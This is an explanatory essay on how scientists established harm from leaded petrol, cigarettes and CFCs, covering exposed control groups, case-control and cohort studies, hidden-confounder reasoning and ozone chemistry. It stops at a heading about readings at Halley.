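Suppose, using an invented figure, that every 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood lowers a person's IQ by 3 points. An investigator compares garage workers with office workers in the same city.

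| Group | Blood lead, micrograms per decilitre | IQ points lost |
|---|---|---|
| People before lead mining | close to 0 | 0 |
| Office workers | 20 | 6 |
| Garage workers | 25 | 7.5 |

The investigator finds a difference of 1.5 points between the garage and the office. The garage workers have really lost 7.5 points, so the study has picked up only a fifth of the harm. The office workers have lost 6 points and appear in the results as healthy. In general, if harm rises in a straight line with exposure,

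measured share of the harm = (E − C) / (E − N)

where E is the level in the exposed group, C the level in the controls and N the natural level. When the controls carry as much lead as the exposed group, the investigator finds nothing at all, however bad the harm is.

The smaller difference is also much harder to detect, because IQ scores vary widely between people, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A study needs about 65 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 7.5-point difference. For a 1.5-point difference it needs about 1,600 in each group, because detecting a difference one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many people. Leake's study had 57 garage workers who handled leaded petrol and 21 who did not, and it did not measure IQ.

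### Clair Patterson and natural lead

Clair Patterson, of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had worked out the age of the Earth from the proportions of lead isotopes in rocks and meteorites. This required measuring tiny amounts of lead, but lead from the air, chemicals and glassware kept contaminating his samples. So he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water and chemicals, where people worked in gowns and masks.

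Lead contamination in laboratories had hidden the problem Kehoe was supposed to be studying. If an ancient bone contains 0.01 units of lead and a modern bone contains 1 unit, a laboratory that accidentally adds 1 unit to every sample will measure 1.01 units in the ancient bone and 2 in the modern one. The modern bone has 100 times as much lead but appears to have only about twice as much.

In 1965 Patterson argued that people were using "normal" to mean two different things. He called the amounts that people commonly had in their bodies "typical", and kept "natural" for the amounts that existed before humans spread lead around. Caltech's *Lead*, an article in the institute's magazine that October, gives his estimates of how much lead an American absorbed each day:

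| Source | Natural, micrograms a day | Typical in 1965, micrograms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| City air | 0.004 | 10 |
| Cigarettes, a pack and a half a day | none | 10 |

Patterson thought that the average American's body held about 100 times as much lead as it naturally would. Average blood lead was 0.25 parts per million, or roughly 25 micrograms per decilitre, about a third to a half of the 50 to 80 at which doctors recognized poisoning. Kehoe compared people with the poisoning level and saw a margin of safety, while Patterson compared them with the natural level.

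In 1965, the evidence for natural lead levels was indirect. Patterson had estimated them from the abundance of chemically related metals, such as barium and calcium, in the environment and in the body. His article mentions that frozen mammoths and old bones might one day provide direct measurements. A sceptic could reasonably have asked for such measurements before accepting his estimates.

Patterson had stronger evidence of where the lead came from. Lead from different ores contains different proportions of isotopes. He and his colleagues found the same proportions in Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow from a remote slope of Mount Lassen, in northern California, but different proportions in lead that had settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times. In Greenland, each year's snow buries the last, so the team could date the lead by slicing cores of the ice. The amount had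 risen substantially over the previous few decades.

Later he measured lead in mummies from before the Iron Age. In *Natural skeletal levels of lead in Homo sapiens sapiens* (1991), Patterson, Ericson and colleagues analysed the teeth and bones of 23 Native Americans who had lived 700 to 1,000 years ago in places that industrial lead had not reached. Estimates of how far modern levels exceed natural ones have varied with the samples. Needleman and Gee give about 600 times, and later comparisons of bone suggested about 1,000. Kehoe could not have found this gap by studying Mexican farmers, because they had also been exposed to lead.

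Kehoe was one of the reviewers of Patterson's 1965 paper. He called its estimates of natural lead "remarkably naive" and recommended publishing it so that other scientists could see how bad it was. He also argued that people seemed able to adapt to the extra lead, but Patterson thought a few thousand years was far too short for the body to evolve a tolerance. Kehoe thought a person either had lead poisoning or did not. Patterson told a Senate committee in 1966 that the harm increased gradually with the dose, and that classical poisoning was only the extreme end. When the chairman asked whether it made sense to separate natural from typical levels, Patterson replied that it did unless the purpose was to sell lead.

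Government scientists measured lead in the air and in people's blood in three American cities. In 1965 they reported that blood lead was well within the accepted range for humans. But that range was based on people who were also exposed to lead.

### Lead in milk teeth

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first proposed a health rule for lead in petrol in February 1972. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the agency had by then moved from counting cases of poisoning to relying on changes in how the body makes haem, the part of the blood that carries oxygen. These changes appeared at blood lead levels above 40 micrograms, and the agency treated them as early steps towards nerve damage. Few scientists would support the rule in public, partly because few published studies backed it.

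Needleman looked for harm in children who seemed well. Blood mostly reflects recent exposure to lead, so a child who swallowed a lot at two may have an ordinary blood test at seven, but teeth and bones keep lead for years. He and his colleagues collected milk teeth shed by young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston and measured the lead in the dentine, the layer under the enamel. For their 1979 study, they gave IQ and other tests to 58 children with high levels and 100 with low ones. The high-lead group's average IQ was about 102, around four and a half points below the low-lead group's, and none of the 39 other factors they examined explained the gap. Teachers also rated the classroom behaviour of more than 2,000 children, and reported more distraction and disorder at each higher level of lead in the teeth.

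The low-lead children had grown up near the same traffic, so the formula above applies to them too. If lead was the cause, four and a half points was probably an underestimate of its effect.

It was reasonable to question whether lead was the cause, because children with more lead often come from poorer families and older houses, and either could lower test scores. The psychologist Claire Ernhart criticized how Needleman had selected the children and adjusted for family background. In 1983, an expert panel advising the EPA decided that the study neither proved nor disproved an effect. Needleman reanalysed the data and still found one, and the agency used his new results in its 1986 review of lead. In 1991, Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused him of scientific misconduct. A hearing at the University of Pittsburgh, where he worked, cleared him in 1992. Federal investigators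 later reached the same conclusion, although they found errors in the paper.

British scientists were slower to accept the effect. A government committee said in 1980 that it could not reach clear conclusions about whether small amounts of lead affected children's intelligence. Advisers to the Medical Research Council wrote in 1988 that the evidence was consistent with a small harmful effect but could not establish that the lead levels ordinarily found in cities were harmful.

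Studies of other children did more than any inquiry to settle the question. In 2005 researchers pooled seven studies that had followed groups of children as they grew up. An increase in blood lead from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about six IQ points, and an increase from 10 to 20 with a considerably smaller further loss. Each additional microgram therefore does the most harm at levels that would have seemed too low to investigate in the 1960s. The worked example assumed that harm rises in a straight line with blood lead, so it probably makes exposed controls look like a better comparison group than they are. A study that compared children at 10 with children at 20 would miss the first and larger part of the damage, because both groups had already suffered it.

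### What happened when the lead came out

Researchers could not find an unexposed city, but in the 1970s American refiners began to take lead out of petrol. A national health survey was already collecting blood samples. Between 1976 and 1980 refiners halved the amount of lead they used in petrol, and average blood lead fell by 37 per cent.

Dividing the 37 per cent fall in blood lead by the 50 per cent fall in petrol lead suggests that petrol accounted, directly or indirectly, for nearly three quarters of the lead in people's blood. That estimate is probably too high, because manufacturers were also starting to remove lead from other products, including the solder in food cans. From 1975 to 1984, lead in city air fell almost as much as lead in petrol, by 71 per cent compared with 73 per cent.

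The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976, 3.2 in 1991 and 2.0 in 2000. As children's levels dropped, researchers could for the first time study large numbers of children with very little lead and compare others with them. They found harm at lower and lower levels, and American health officials kept lowering the level at which they considered a child's blood lead elevated:

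| Period | Level, micrograms per decilitre |
|---|---|
| 1960s | 60 |
| 1970s | 40, then 30 |
| 1980s | 25 |
| 1990s | 10 |
| From 2012 | 5 |
| From 2021 | 3.5 |

The average child in 1976 had a lead level well within the 1960s safety standard, but 78 per cent of American children aged one to five in the late 1970s had too much lead by the standard of the 1990s.

Officials can set such a level from evidence of harm or from what is common in the population. In 1982 the British government chose 25 micrograms after a survey showed that the vast majority of people were already below it. The science policy scholar Erik Millstone, writing in Needleman and Gee's chapter, objects that such a target required nobody to do anything more. The current American figure is also statistical, since it marks roughly the 2.5 per cent of young children with the highest blood lead levels, but health officials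 use it to decide which children need help first and do not claim that lower levels are safe. The systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* states the present consensus that no level of lead is safe.

### Why five points matter

Industry representatives dismissed a loss of five IQ points as small. Such a loss is usually small for one person, and nobody could detect it, because a person's score can vary by several points from day to day. Across a whole population, the effect is easiest to see in the number of people with very low or very high scores.

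IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100. In a population of a million, about 23,000 people score below 70, the usual threshold for intellectual disability, and the same number score above 130. If everyone loses five points, the number below 70 roughly doubles to about 48,000, and the number above 130 falls by more than half to about 10,000. This calculation assumes that lead lowers everyone's score equally, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

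Nobody would have noticed such a shift from school results. Test publishers periodically rescale scores to bring the average back to 100, so a loss shared by a whole generation doesn't show in the scores. A teacher in 1975 who saw twice as many struggling pupils as a teacher in 1925 could have blamed any number of changes in schools and families.

### Estimates of the total damage

Researchers estimate the total IQ lost to lead by combining surveys of blood lead with the relationship between lead and IQ found in studies such as a 2005 pooled analysis. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben did this in 2022 for every American alive in 2015. They estimated that more than 170 million had over 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood as young children, and that Americans had lost about 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 each on average. The estimated average was nearly six points for people born in the late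 1960s, who were small children when petrol contained the most lead. For the years before national surveys began, the researchers had to infer children's blood lead from the amount of lead in petrol. Any error in the relationship between lead and IQ also affects the total.

Needleman and Gee cite estimates that the average American IQ rose five or six points as blood lead fell. This gain is estimated to be worth 100 to 300 billion dollars for the children born in each year, mostly because people with higher scores tend to earn more.

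Petrol is no longer the main source, but children still take in lead from old paint, contaminated soil, cookware and battery recycling. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana estimated in 2023 that children under five worldwide lost 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019. They also estimated that lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and strokes that year, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 8.3 million. An earlier global estimate for the same year was under a million deaths, mainly because it counted only lead's effect on blood pressure. The estimates differ partly because heart disease is common and has many causes, and doctors cannot tell whether lead contributed to a particular patient's heart attack.

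## Proving that cigarettes cause a common disease

Researchers studying cigarettes could find people who had never been exposed, but those studying leaded petrol could not. Non-smokers were a minority among British men, about 80 per cent of whom smoked in 1950, according to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005). They had also chosen not to smoke, so they might differ from smokers in income, work, temperament or family history, any of which could affect their health. A randomised experiment would have solved this problem, but researchers could not make thousands of people smoke for thirty years.

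Lung cancer also occurs in people who never smoke, and most smokers never get it. Richard Doll, who did much of the early research, later pointed out that he had called smoking "a cause" of the disease and not "the cause".

### Better diagnosis, car exhaust and road tar

Doctors in England and Wales recorded 612 deaths from lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Many experts thought all or most of the rise was due to better diagnosis, because doctors had become better at recognizing tumours that they would once have recorded as bronchitis. Percy Stocks, a government medical statistician, doubted this because recorded deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities, where better diagnosis should have had the most effect.

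Experts who accepted that lung cancer was becoming more common often blamed the air. Cars, tarred roads, gas works and coal fires gave off fumes or dust. Men, who had most of the cancers, were also more exposed to exhaust than women. In the 1920s some also suggested poison gas from the First World War or the influenza of 1918–19, as *Epidemiological science and cancer control* recounts. Cigarette smoking and motor traffic had both increased over the same decades, so national totals could not show which was responsible.

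In 1939 the German doctor Franz Müller compared 86 men who had lung cancer with 86 healthy men of similar ages. Only 3 of the patients were non-smokers, compared with 14 of the healthy men. A second German study, by Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger in 1943, also linked the disease to smoking. Researchers in Germany noticed both studies, but scientists writing in English seldom cited them until much later, partly because of the war, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. The studies were also small, and readers could reasonably question how Müller had picked his healthy men.

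In Britain the cancer researcher Ernest Kennaway had also pointed to cigarettes. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the British debate, explains that his work carried little weight because it rested on statistical correlations, which few people then accepted as an explanation of disease. But he and Stocks helped persuade the Medical Research Council, which funded British medical research, to hold a conference on lung cancer in February 1947. The council then commissioned a larger study from Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill.

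### Interviews in twenty hospitals

Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, reported a case-control study, which compares people who have a disease (cases) with similar people who don't (controls). Twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients between April 1948 and October 1949. Almoners, as hospital social workers were then called, asked each lung cancer patient how much they had smoked and when. They put the same questions to another patient of the same sex and age group, usually in the same hospital, who did not have cancer. Anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker. The results for men were:

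| Men | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer patients | 647 | 2 |
| Patients without cancer | 622 | 27 |

These figures do not give the risk of lung cancer directly, because the investigators decided how many people with and without the disease to interview. They can, however, compare odds. The odds that a lung cancer patient was a smoker were 647 to 2, or about 324 to 1. For the other patients they were 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

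(647 × 27) / (622 × 2) ≈ 14

For an uncommon disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. In a hypothetical city, 1,344 of 960,000 male smokers and 4 of 40,000 male non-smokers get lung cancer, so the smokers' risk is 14 times as high. An investigator who interviews half the men with cancer and one in a thousand of the others will meet 672 smokers and 2 non-smokers with cancer, and 959 smokers and 40 non-smokers without it. The odds ratio among the men interviewed is also 14, because interviewing a larger or smaller share of the men with cancer, or of those without it, changes the numbers of smokers and non-smokers in that group by the same proportion.

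The figure of 14 was very uncertain because only two of the men with cancer were non-smokers, and two more would have halved it. A standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 3 to 59. Even so, Doll and Hill put the odds against chance explaining the whole difference at more than a million to one. An American study by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham, also published in 1950, found that 1.3 per cent of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6 per cent of other hospital patients. Those percentages give an odds ratio of about 13.

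Doll and Hill then looked for errors in their own study. They had hoped that the interviewers would not know which kind of cancer a patient had, but the interviewers knew in all but 61 of 1,732 cases and might have pressed lung cancer patients harder about smoking. However, 209 of the people interviewed as lung cancer patients turned out not to have the disease. Only 8 per cent of these 209 smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 25 per cent of the true lung cancer patients. Their smoking habits matched those of the other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' expectations had not produced the result.

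A sick person might also exaggerate how much they had smoked, but patients with other chest diseases had not done so. The cancer could not have led people to smoke either, because they had all started before they had symptoms. Doll and Hill concluded that smoking was an important factor in producing lung cancer.

### Following healthy people

Critics could still object that hospital patients were an odd comparison group and that everyone had described their habits after falling ill. Researchers therefore asked healthy people about their smoking and waited to see who died. Doll and Hill enrolled 40,701 British doctors in the early 1950s. In the first four and a half years, 84 of the men aged 35 and over died of lung cancer. The yearly lung cancer death rate per 100,000 was 7 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers. Heavy smokers were about 24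 times as likely to die of the disease as non-smokers. The 1950 study had estimated about 50 times, but described that figure as speculative.

In the United States, volunteers for the American Cancer Society enrolled 187,783 men. *The Case Against the Cigarette*, an article by the epidemiologist Abraham Lilienfeld in *The Nation*, gave the annual lung cancer death rates as 12.8 per 100,000 for men who had never smoked and 127.2 for cigarette smokers.

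These studies measured the risk itself, and nobody's illness could have affected what they said about smoking. They also showed that people who quit smoking had a lower risk than those who continued. In their 1950 hospital interviews, Doll and Hill had found no link between smoking and other chest diseases or other cancers, and thought smoking might cause only lung cancer. The follow-up studies found that smokers also died more often of heart disease, stroke, chronic lung disease and several other cancers. Some of the 1950 controls were probably in hospital because of smoking, which would have made the link between smoking and lung cancer look weaker than it was.

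### Fisher's gene and Berkson's volunteers

Ronald Fisher, a geneticist and one of the most eminent statisticians of his time, thought the evidence proved much less. He smoked a pipe and was a paid consultant to the tobacco manufacturers, but his arguments still deserve an answer. In his lecture *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he accepted that the first studies justified further research but complained that later ones had mostly repeated the same kind of evidence. In letters collected in the pamphlet *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959), he offered two other explanations for the link between smoking and lung cancer. The early stages of cancer might irritate the lungs and make people want to smoke, or the same genes might incline people to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer.

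Fisher had evidence that genes influence smoking. Among 51 pairs of identical twins from Germany, 12 (24 per cent) had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 non-identical pairs (about half). Identical twins might copy each other more than non-identical twins do, so he also obtained data on British twins, most of them women. Of 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, 23 had similar smoking habits, about the same proportion as among those who grew up together. But these data did not show whether the genes that influence smoking also cause lung cancer, or how strongly.

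Fisher also used Doll and Hill's own figures on inhaling. If smoke in the lungs caused cancer, smokers who inhaled should have had more of it, but the smokers with lung cancer were slightly less likely than other smokers to say they inhaled. He remarked that anyone who believed cigarettes caused the disease should also believe that inhaling prevented it. The finding was a puzzle for a theory of how smoke did its harm, but it did not compare smokers with non-smokers. Using the study's non-smokers as the baseline, the original counts in Fisher's table give an odds ratio for lung cancer of about 13 for men who inhaled and 17 for men who smoked without inhaling, so both groups had far more cancer than non-smokers. The difference in inhaling also disappeared when Doll and Hill compared the lung cancer patients with all the other patients they had interviewed.

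Neither of Fisher's explanations could account for the rise in lung cancer, because a population's genes change very little in 25 years. He admitted this but argued that cigarettes could not explain the rise either. Women had taken up smoking in large numbers over the previous fifty years and men's smoking had hardly increased, yet lung cancer was rising faster in men.

Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, objected instead that people who join a follow-up study are not typical. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that fatal illness is equally common among smokers and non-smokers when the study begins. If all the sick smokers join but only half the sick non-smokers do, the smokers in the study will die at twice the rate of the non-smokers. A ninefold difference would require every sick smoker to join and eight out of nine sick non-smokers to stay out. The difference would also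 fade within a few years, as the people who were ill at the start died. It did not fade among the British doctors, whom researchers followed for 50 years. Berkson still disagreed after the American government accepted the link in 1964, according to a note in *Diagnosis*, an archived question-and-answer article on lung cancer surgery.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

In 1959, Jerome Cornfield of the US National Institutes of Health and five co-authors replied to Fisher in *Smoking and lung cancer*. They asked how strong a hidden factor would have to be to produce the whole association between smoking and lung cancer if smoking had no effect, rather than trying to prove that no such factor existed.

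Suppose that a hidden factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k, that a share p₁ of smokers have it, and that a share p₀ of non-smokers do. If cigarettes are harmless, smokers will still appear to have a higher risk:

apparent relative risk = [1 + p₁(k − 1)] / [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

This can never be greater than k, however many smokers have the factor. Nor can it be greater than p₁/p₀, however deadly the factor is. So if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, the factor must raise the risk at least ninefold and must also be at least nine times as common among smokers. In practice, it would have to be more extreme than that in at least one of these respects. The formula gives these examples for a ninefold risk:

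| Hidden factor multiplies risk by | Share of smokers who have it | Share of non-smokers who have it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 50% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 10.2% |
| 100 | 50% | 4.7% |

To explain the link without smoking as a cause, a gene that half of smokers carried and that raised the risk 20-fold would have to be 57 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. The British doctors' results are even harder to explain this way, because any hidden factor would have to be at least 24 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers. Cornfield and colleagues wrote that nobody had found or suggested such a factor. Fisher died in 1962 without replying to them.

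He was right that such a gene might exist. Geneticists have since found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer. Among people who smoke the same amount, those who carry two copies have about 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer of those who carry none, according to *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026). By Cornfield's formula, a factor that multiplies the risk by 1.7 cannot produce an apparent relative risk above 1.7.

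Later statisticians applied a similar test to a study in which the epidemiologist Cuyler Hammond matched 36,975 heavy smokers with non-smokers of similar background, occupation and health. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) reports that in 122 pairs exactly one of the two men died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those pairs it was the smoker. Chance could not plausibly explain that result even if a hidden factor had made the man who died in each of these pairs five times as likely as the other to be the smoker. If the factor had made him about six times as likely, chance would become a possible explanation.

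The statistician Milo Schield argues that the 1959 reply shifted the burden of proof. Critics had only needed to say that some other factor might be responsible, but now they had to name one strong enough to explain the link. He also quotes the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke, who complains that people later misused the argument by dismissing any relative risk below about three. A hidden factor can more easily explain a small relative risk, but that doesn't mean a hidden factor is responsible for it.

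A small relative risk can still mean a large harm. Suppose smoking raises the death rate from a common disease by 30 per cent, and the disease kills 600 in every 100,000 non-smokers a year. Smokers would suffer 180 extra deaths per 100,000 a year. Among the British doctors, heavy smokers suffered 159 extra deaths per 100,000 a year from lung cancer. Smoking would cause more deaths from the common disease than from lung cancer, but researchers could prove far more easily that it causes lung cancer.

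### The official reports and Hill's viewpoints

In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital doctors in England, told the British public that smoking caused lung cancer. According to Charlton's *Children and tobacco* (1992), the research had barely reached the public until then, and men's tobacco use fell at about the same time. In January 1964 a committee of experts from different sciences, appointed by the US Surgeon General to review the evidence, published *Smoking and Health*. The committee concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men and had far more effect than any other factor. It thought the evidence for women was less extensive but pointed the same way.

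The committee had 25 case-control studies, all but two of which had found a statistically significant link, and seven follow-up studies. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, which re-examines the committee's reasoning, gives a combined odds ratio of 5.4 for the case-control studies. The follow-up studies gave an average ratio of 10.8. The committee rejected two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no extra deaths among tobacco workers, many of whom smoked heavily. Those studies had compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and had not recorded which workers smoked.

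In 1965 Hill listed nine aspects of an association to consider before deciding that one thing causes another. The table applies them to smoking and lung cancer.

| Hill's viewpoint | Smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|
| Strength | Smokers had about ten times the risk. |
| Consistency | Hospital interviews and follow-up studies agreed, in several countries. |
| Specificity | Weak, because smoking is also linked to many other diseases. |
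| Temporality | People smoked for decades before they fell ill. |
| Biological gradient | The risk rose with the number of cigarettes. |
| Plausibility | Tar from cigarettes caused cancer on the skin of mice. |
| Coherence | Deaths rose after cigarettes became popular, and first in men. |
| Experiment | People who gave up had a lower risk. |
| Analogy | Asbestos, another thing people breathe in, also causes lung cancer. |

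Hill gave consistent results the most weight when they came from different methods, since repeating one type of study could repeat its mistakes. This partly answers Fisher's complaint about repetition, because patients' faulty memories could distort the hospital interviews but not the follow-up studies. Hill's argument about the strength of the association was much the same as Cornfield's. He argued, as quoted in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, that any other explanation would need "some feature of life so intimately linked with cigarette smoking" that researchers should easily have found it.

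Hill did not mean his nine viewpoints as a checklist, and warned that none of them could settle whether an association is causal. University courses often teach them as one anyway, according to *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, although he gave no rule for deciding whether an association passes each test or how many it must pass. Some can mislead, including specificity, the idea that a cause should produce one particular disease. Berkson thought it suspicious that smokers died more often of so many diseases, but tobacco smoke contains thousands of substances, so there is no reason to expect it to damage only one organ. Plausibility depends on what biologists know at the time. In 1950 Doll and Hill knew of only one substance in tobacco smoke that might cause cancer, arsenic, and thought it might come from insecticides sprayed on the crop.

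### Mechanism and lag

In 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer, although scientists could not yet trace the steps from a cigarette to a tumour. They had evidence from mouse experiments and knew of several cancer-causing substances in smoke, but nobody showed how smoke damages a particular gene until 1996. That year Mikhail Denissenko, Gerd Pfeifer and colleagues exposed human cells to a chemical that the body makes from benzo[a]pyrene, a substance in tobacco smoke. The chemical attached to P53, a gene that helps to prevent tumours, mostly at the places where lung cancers tend to have mutations.

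Lung cancer deaths rose much faster than tobacco consumption over the 25 years before 1950, and Doll and Hill wondered whether better diagnosis or changes in how tobacco was grown were responsible. The delay between smoking and death helps explain the difference, because most of the people dying in the 1940s had started smoking decades earlier. Many men had also since switched from pipes to cigarettes, which carried a higher risk.

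The same delay answers Fisher's argument about women. Doll and Hill had pointed out in 1950 that most women old enough to get lung cancer had never smoked or had only recently started. In the United States, men's death rate from lung cancer peaked in about 1990, about 27 years after cigarette consumption did. American women generally took up smoking a generation after men, and their death rate kept rising until about 2000.

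## Ozone damage from CFCs, predicted before it was measured

Chemists explained how CFCs would cause harm before the harm was measured, whereas proof that cigarettes cause harm came decades before the mechanism was known. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described how the gases would destroy ozone in the stratosphere, which lies roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up. A widely read journal first reported a large loss eleven years later. Molina and Rowland worked from production figures, a few measurements of the air and laboratory reaction rates, with no patients to count and no control group.

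### Why CFCs looked safe

The refrigerants that CFCs replaced were flammable, corrosive and toxic, and sometimes killed people, according to the science-education site Visionlearning. Thomas Midgley presented the first CFC to American chemists in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and using it to blow out a candle. By 1938 the gas had 15 per cent of the refrigerant market, and by 1968 manufacturers were selling 2.3 billion CFC aerosol cans a year.

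Midgley's demonstration was a fair test of whether a leaking refrigerator would poison or burn its owner. He could not have tested for damage to ozone, because scientists did not fully understand what keeps the ozone layer in balance until the end of the 1960s (Mégie, 2006, *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change*).

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, was the first person to look for CFCs in the open air. He had invented a detector that could find a few CFC molecules per trillion molecules of air. In 1971 and 1972 he took it on the research ship *Shackleton* from Britain to Antarctica and back, and found CFC-11, a common aerosol propellant, wherever he sampled the air. He thought the gases would be useful for tracing winds, and in 1973 he and two colleagues wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*,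 by Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, credits him with warning in 1971 that CFCs were accumulating, but he reported the accumulation without suggesting that it did any harm.

Lovelock was right that breathing CFCs at less than one part per billion would harm nobody. But the amount in the air roughly matched all that factories had ever made, so nothing was removing the gases quickly. Rowland heard about the measurements in 1972 and wondered what would eventually happen to the molecules. Molina joined his laboratory in California the following year and took on the question.

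### The 1974 prediction, step by step

They first looked for anything near the ground that could destroy CFC-11 (CFCl₃) or CFC-12 (CF₂Cl₂), the two most common CFCs. Sunlight there could not, because the molecules do not absorb the wavelengths that get through the ozone layer. The hydroxyl radical (OH), a reactive fragment that breaks down many pollutants, could not attack them without a large input of energy. Rain would not wash them out, because they hardly dissolve in water, and the few measurements at sea suggested that the ocean was not absorbing much either. Living things seemed unlikely to destroy them.

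If factories release P tonnes a year and a molecule lasts τ years on average, the amount in the air eventually settles at

P × τ

because by then as much breaks down each year as factories release. Molina and Rowland calculated that the molecules would last 40 to 150 years. In 1974 the air held only about five years' worth of production. Even if production never grew again, the amount in the air would therefore rise to somewhere between 8 and 30 times its level at the time. They gave the range as 10 to 30.

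CFCs do break down once they drift above most of the ozone, at heights of 20 to 40 kilometres. Ultraviolet light of short wavelength reaches them there and knocks off a chlorine atom:

CFCl₃ + ultraviolet light → CFCl₂ + Cl

To see what the chlorine does, it helps to know how ozone forms. Sunlight splits ordinary oxygen (O₂) into single atoms (O), and each atom joins an O₂ molecule to make ozone (O₃). When ultraviolet light breaks up an ozone molecule, the loose atom usually finds another O₂ and makes ozone again, so the layer absorbs radiation without being used up. Chlorine interferes in two steps:

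Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Net result: O₃ + O → 2 O₂

Each round removes an ozone molecule and a loose oxygen atom that would have formed another ozone molecule. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so chlorine is a catalyst. This is how a gas present at less than one part in a billion could affect a layer with thousands of times as much ozone.

Eventually the chlorine reacts with methane instead and forms hydrogen chloride (HCl), which does not destroy ozone. By Molina and Rowland's figures, a chlorine atom would react with ozone roughly 10,000 times for every time it reacted with methane. OH can then break up the HCl and free the chlorine to react with ozone again. The chlorine leaves the stratosphere permanently only when it drifts down far enough for rain to remove it. Some cycles cause no lasting ozone loss, because ClO also reacts with nitric oxide,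 often about as fast as with oxygen atoms, and this frees the chlorine without a net loss of ozone.

To judge the scale of the damage, Molina and Rowland compared chlorine with nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone naturally by a similar cycle. At 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release about 50 million chlorine atoms a second above each square centimetre of the Earth. Natural processes supplied about the same number of nitric oxide molecules, to within a factor of three. Other scientists had estimated that this much extra nitric oxide, from a planned fleet of supersonic aircraft, would cut ozone by 6 per cent, and ClO reacts with oxygen atoms six times as fast as nitrogen dioxide does. Molina and Rowland concluded that the atmosphere probably could not withstand even the current level of CFC production.

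A sceptic in 1974 could have called this comparison shaky. Mégie writes that the threat from the aircraft proved unfounded a few years later. The chemists who raised that alarm had also used reaction rates to predict a loss that nobody had observed. The CFC case was stronger because the size of the loss, its least certain part, was not what mattered most. Factories were already making the gases, nobody had found a quick way to remove them, and if the calculations were wrong, the chlorine would take decades to clear.

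Molina and Rowland also warned that any damage would keep getting worse for some time after people noticed it, because CFCs take years to rise to the stratosphere. They acknowledged that they had considered only reactions between gases, and that essentially nothing was known about how chlorine might react on the surface of particles there.

### Forecasts that rose and fell

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the question four times in the following decade. Its reports estimated how much of the total ozone would eventually disappear if emissions continued at about their current rate:

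| Report | Predicted eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7%, within a range of 2–20% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Most of these changes came from new laboratory measurements of individual reactions. In 1976 chemists realized that ClO could combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which stores chlorine in a harmless form, so they lowered their forecasts of ozone loss. In 1977 others found that a reaction that produces OH was much faster than previously thought. OH releases chlorine from HCl, so the forecasts rose. Measurements in the early 1980s lowered the estimated amount of OH, and with it the predicted ozone loss.

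No one had found a fault in the catalytic cycle, and by 1976 balloon-borne instruments had detected ClO in the stratosphere. But forecast ozone loss fell from 16 per cent to 3 in five years, which made the theory look weaker. Waiting for better numbers seemed likely to do little harm, and manufacturers encouraged that view. The problem also seemed less urgent because the United States had banned most CFC aerosols and, as Andersen and colleagues show, worldwide emissions stayed level from 1975 to 1984. Emissions then rose quickly until 1987.

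Officials who relaxed in 1984 were following the best estimate available. A loss of 3 per cent would still have meant many thousands of extra skin cancers, but that harm was decades away. They mistook the range of the forecasts for the range of possible outcomes. All the forecasts came from the same kind of model, which included only gas reactions and usually represented the whole atmosphere as a single column of air at 30 degrees north. Changes in the laboratory numbers shifted the forecasts but could not have revealed a process that the models left out.

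Measurements could not settle the matter either. Scientists expected CFCs to reduce average ozone by only about 1 per cent a decade (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018, *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*). Ozone varies far more than that with season and latitude, as charts in *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) show. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite carried two ozone instruments from October 1978, but contamination dulled their optics within a year. An international panel judged the instruments unfit to detect changes as small as the models predicted.

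### Low readings at Halley

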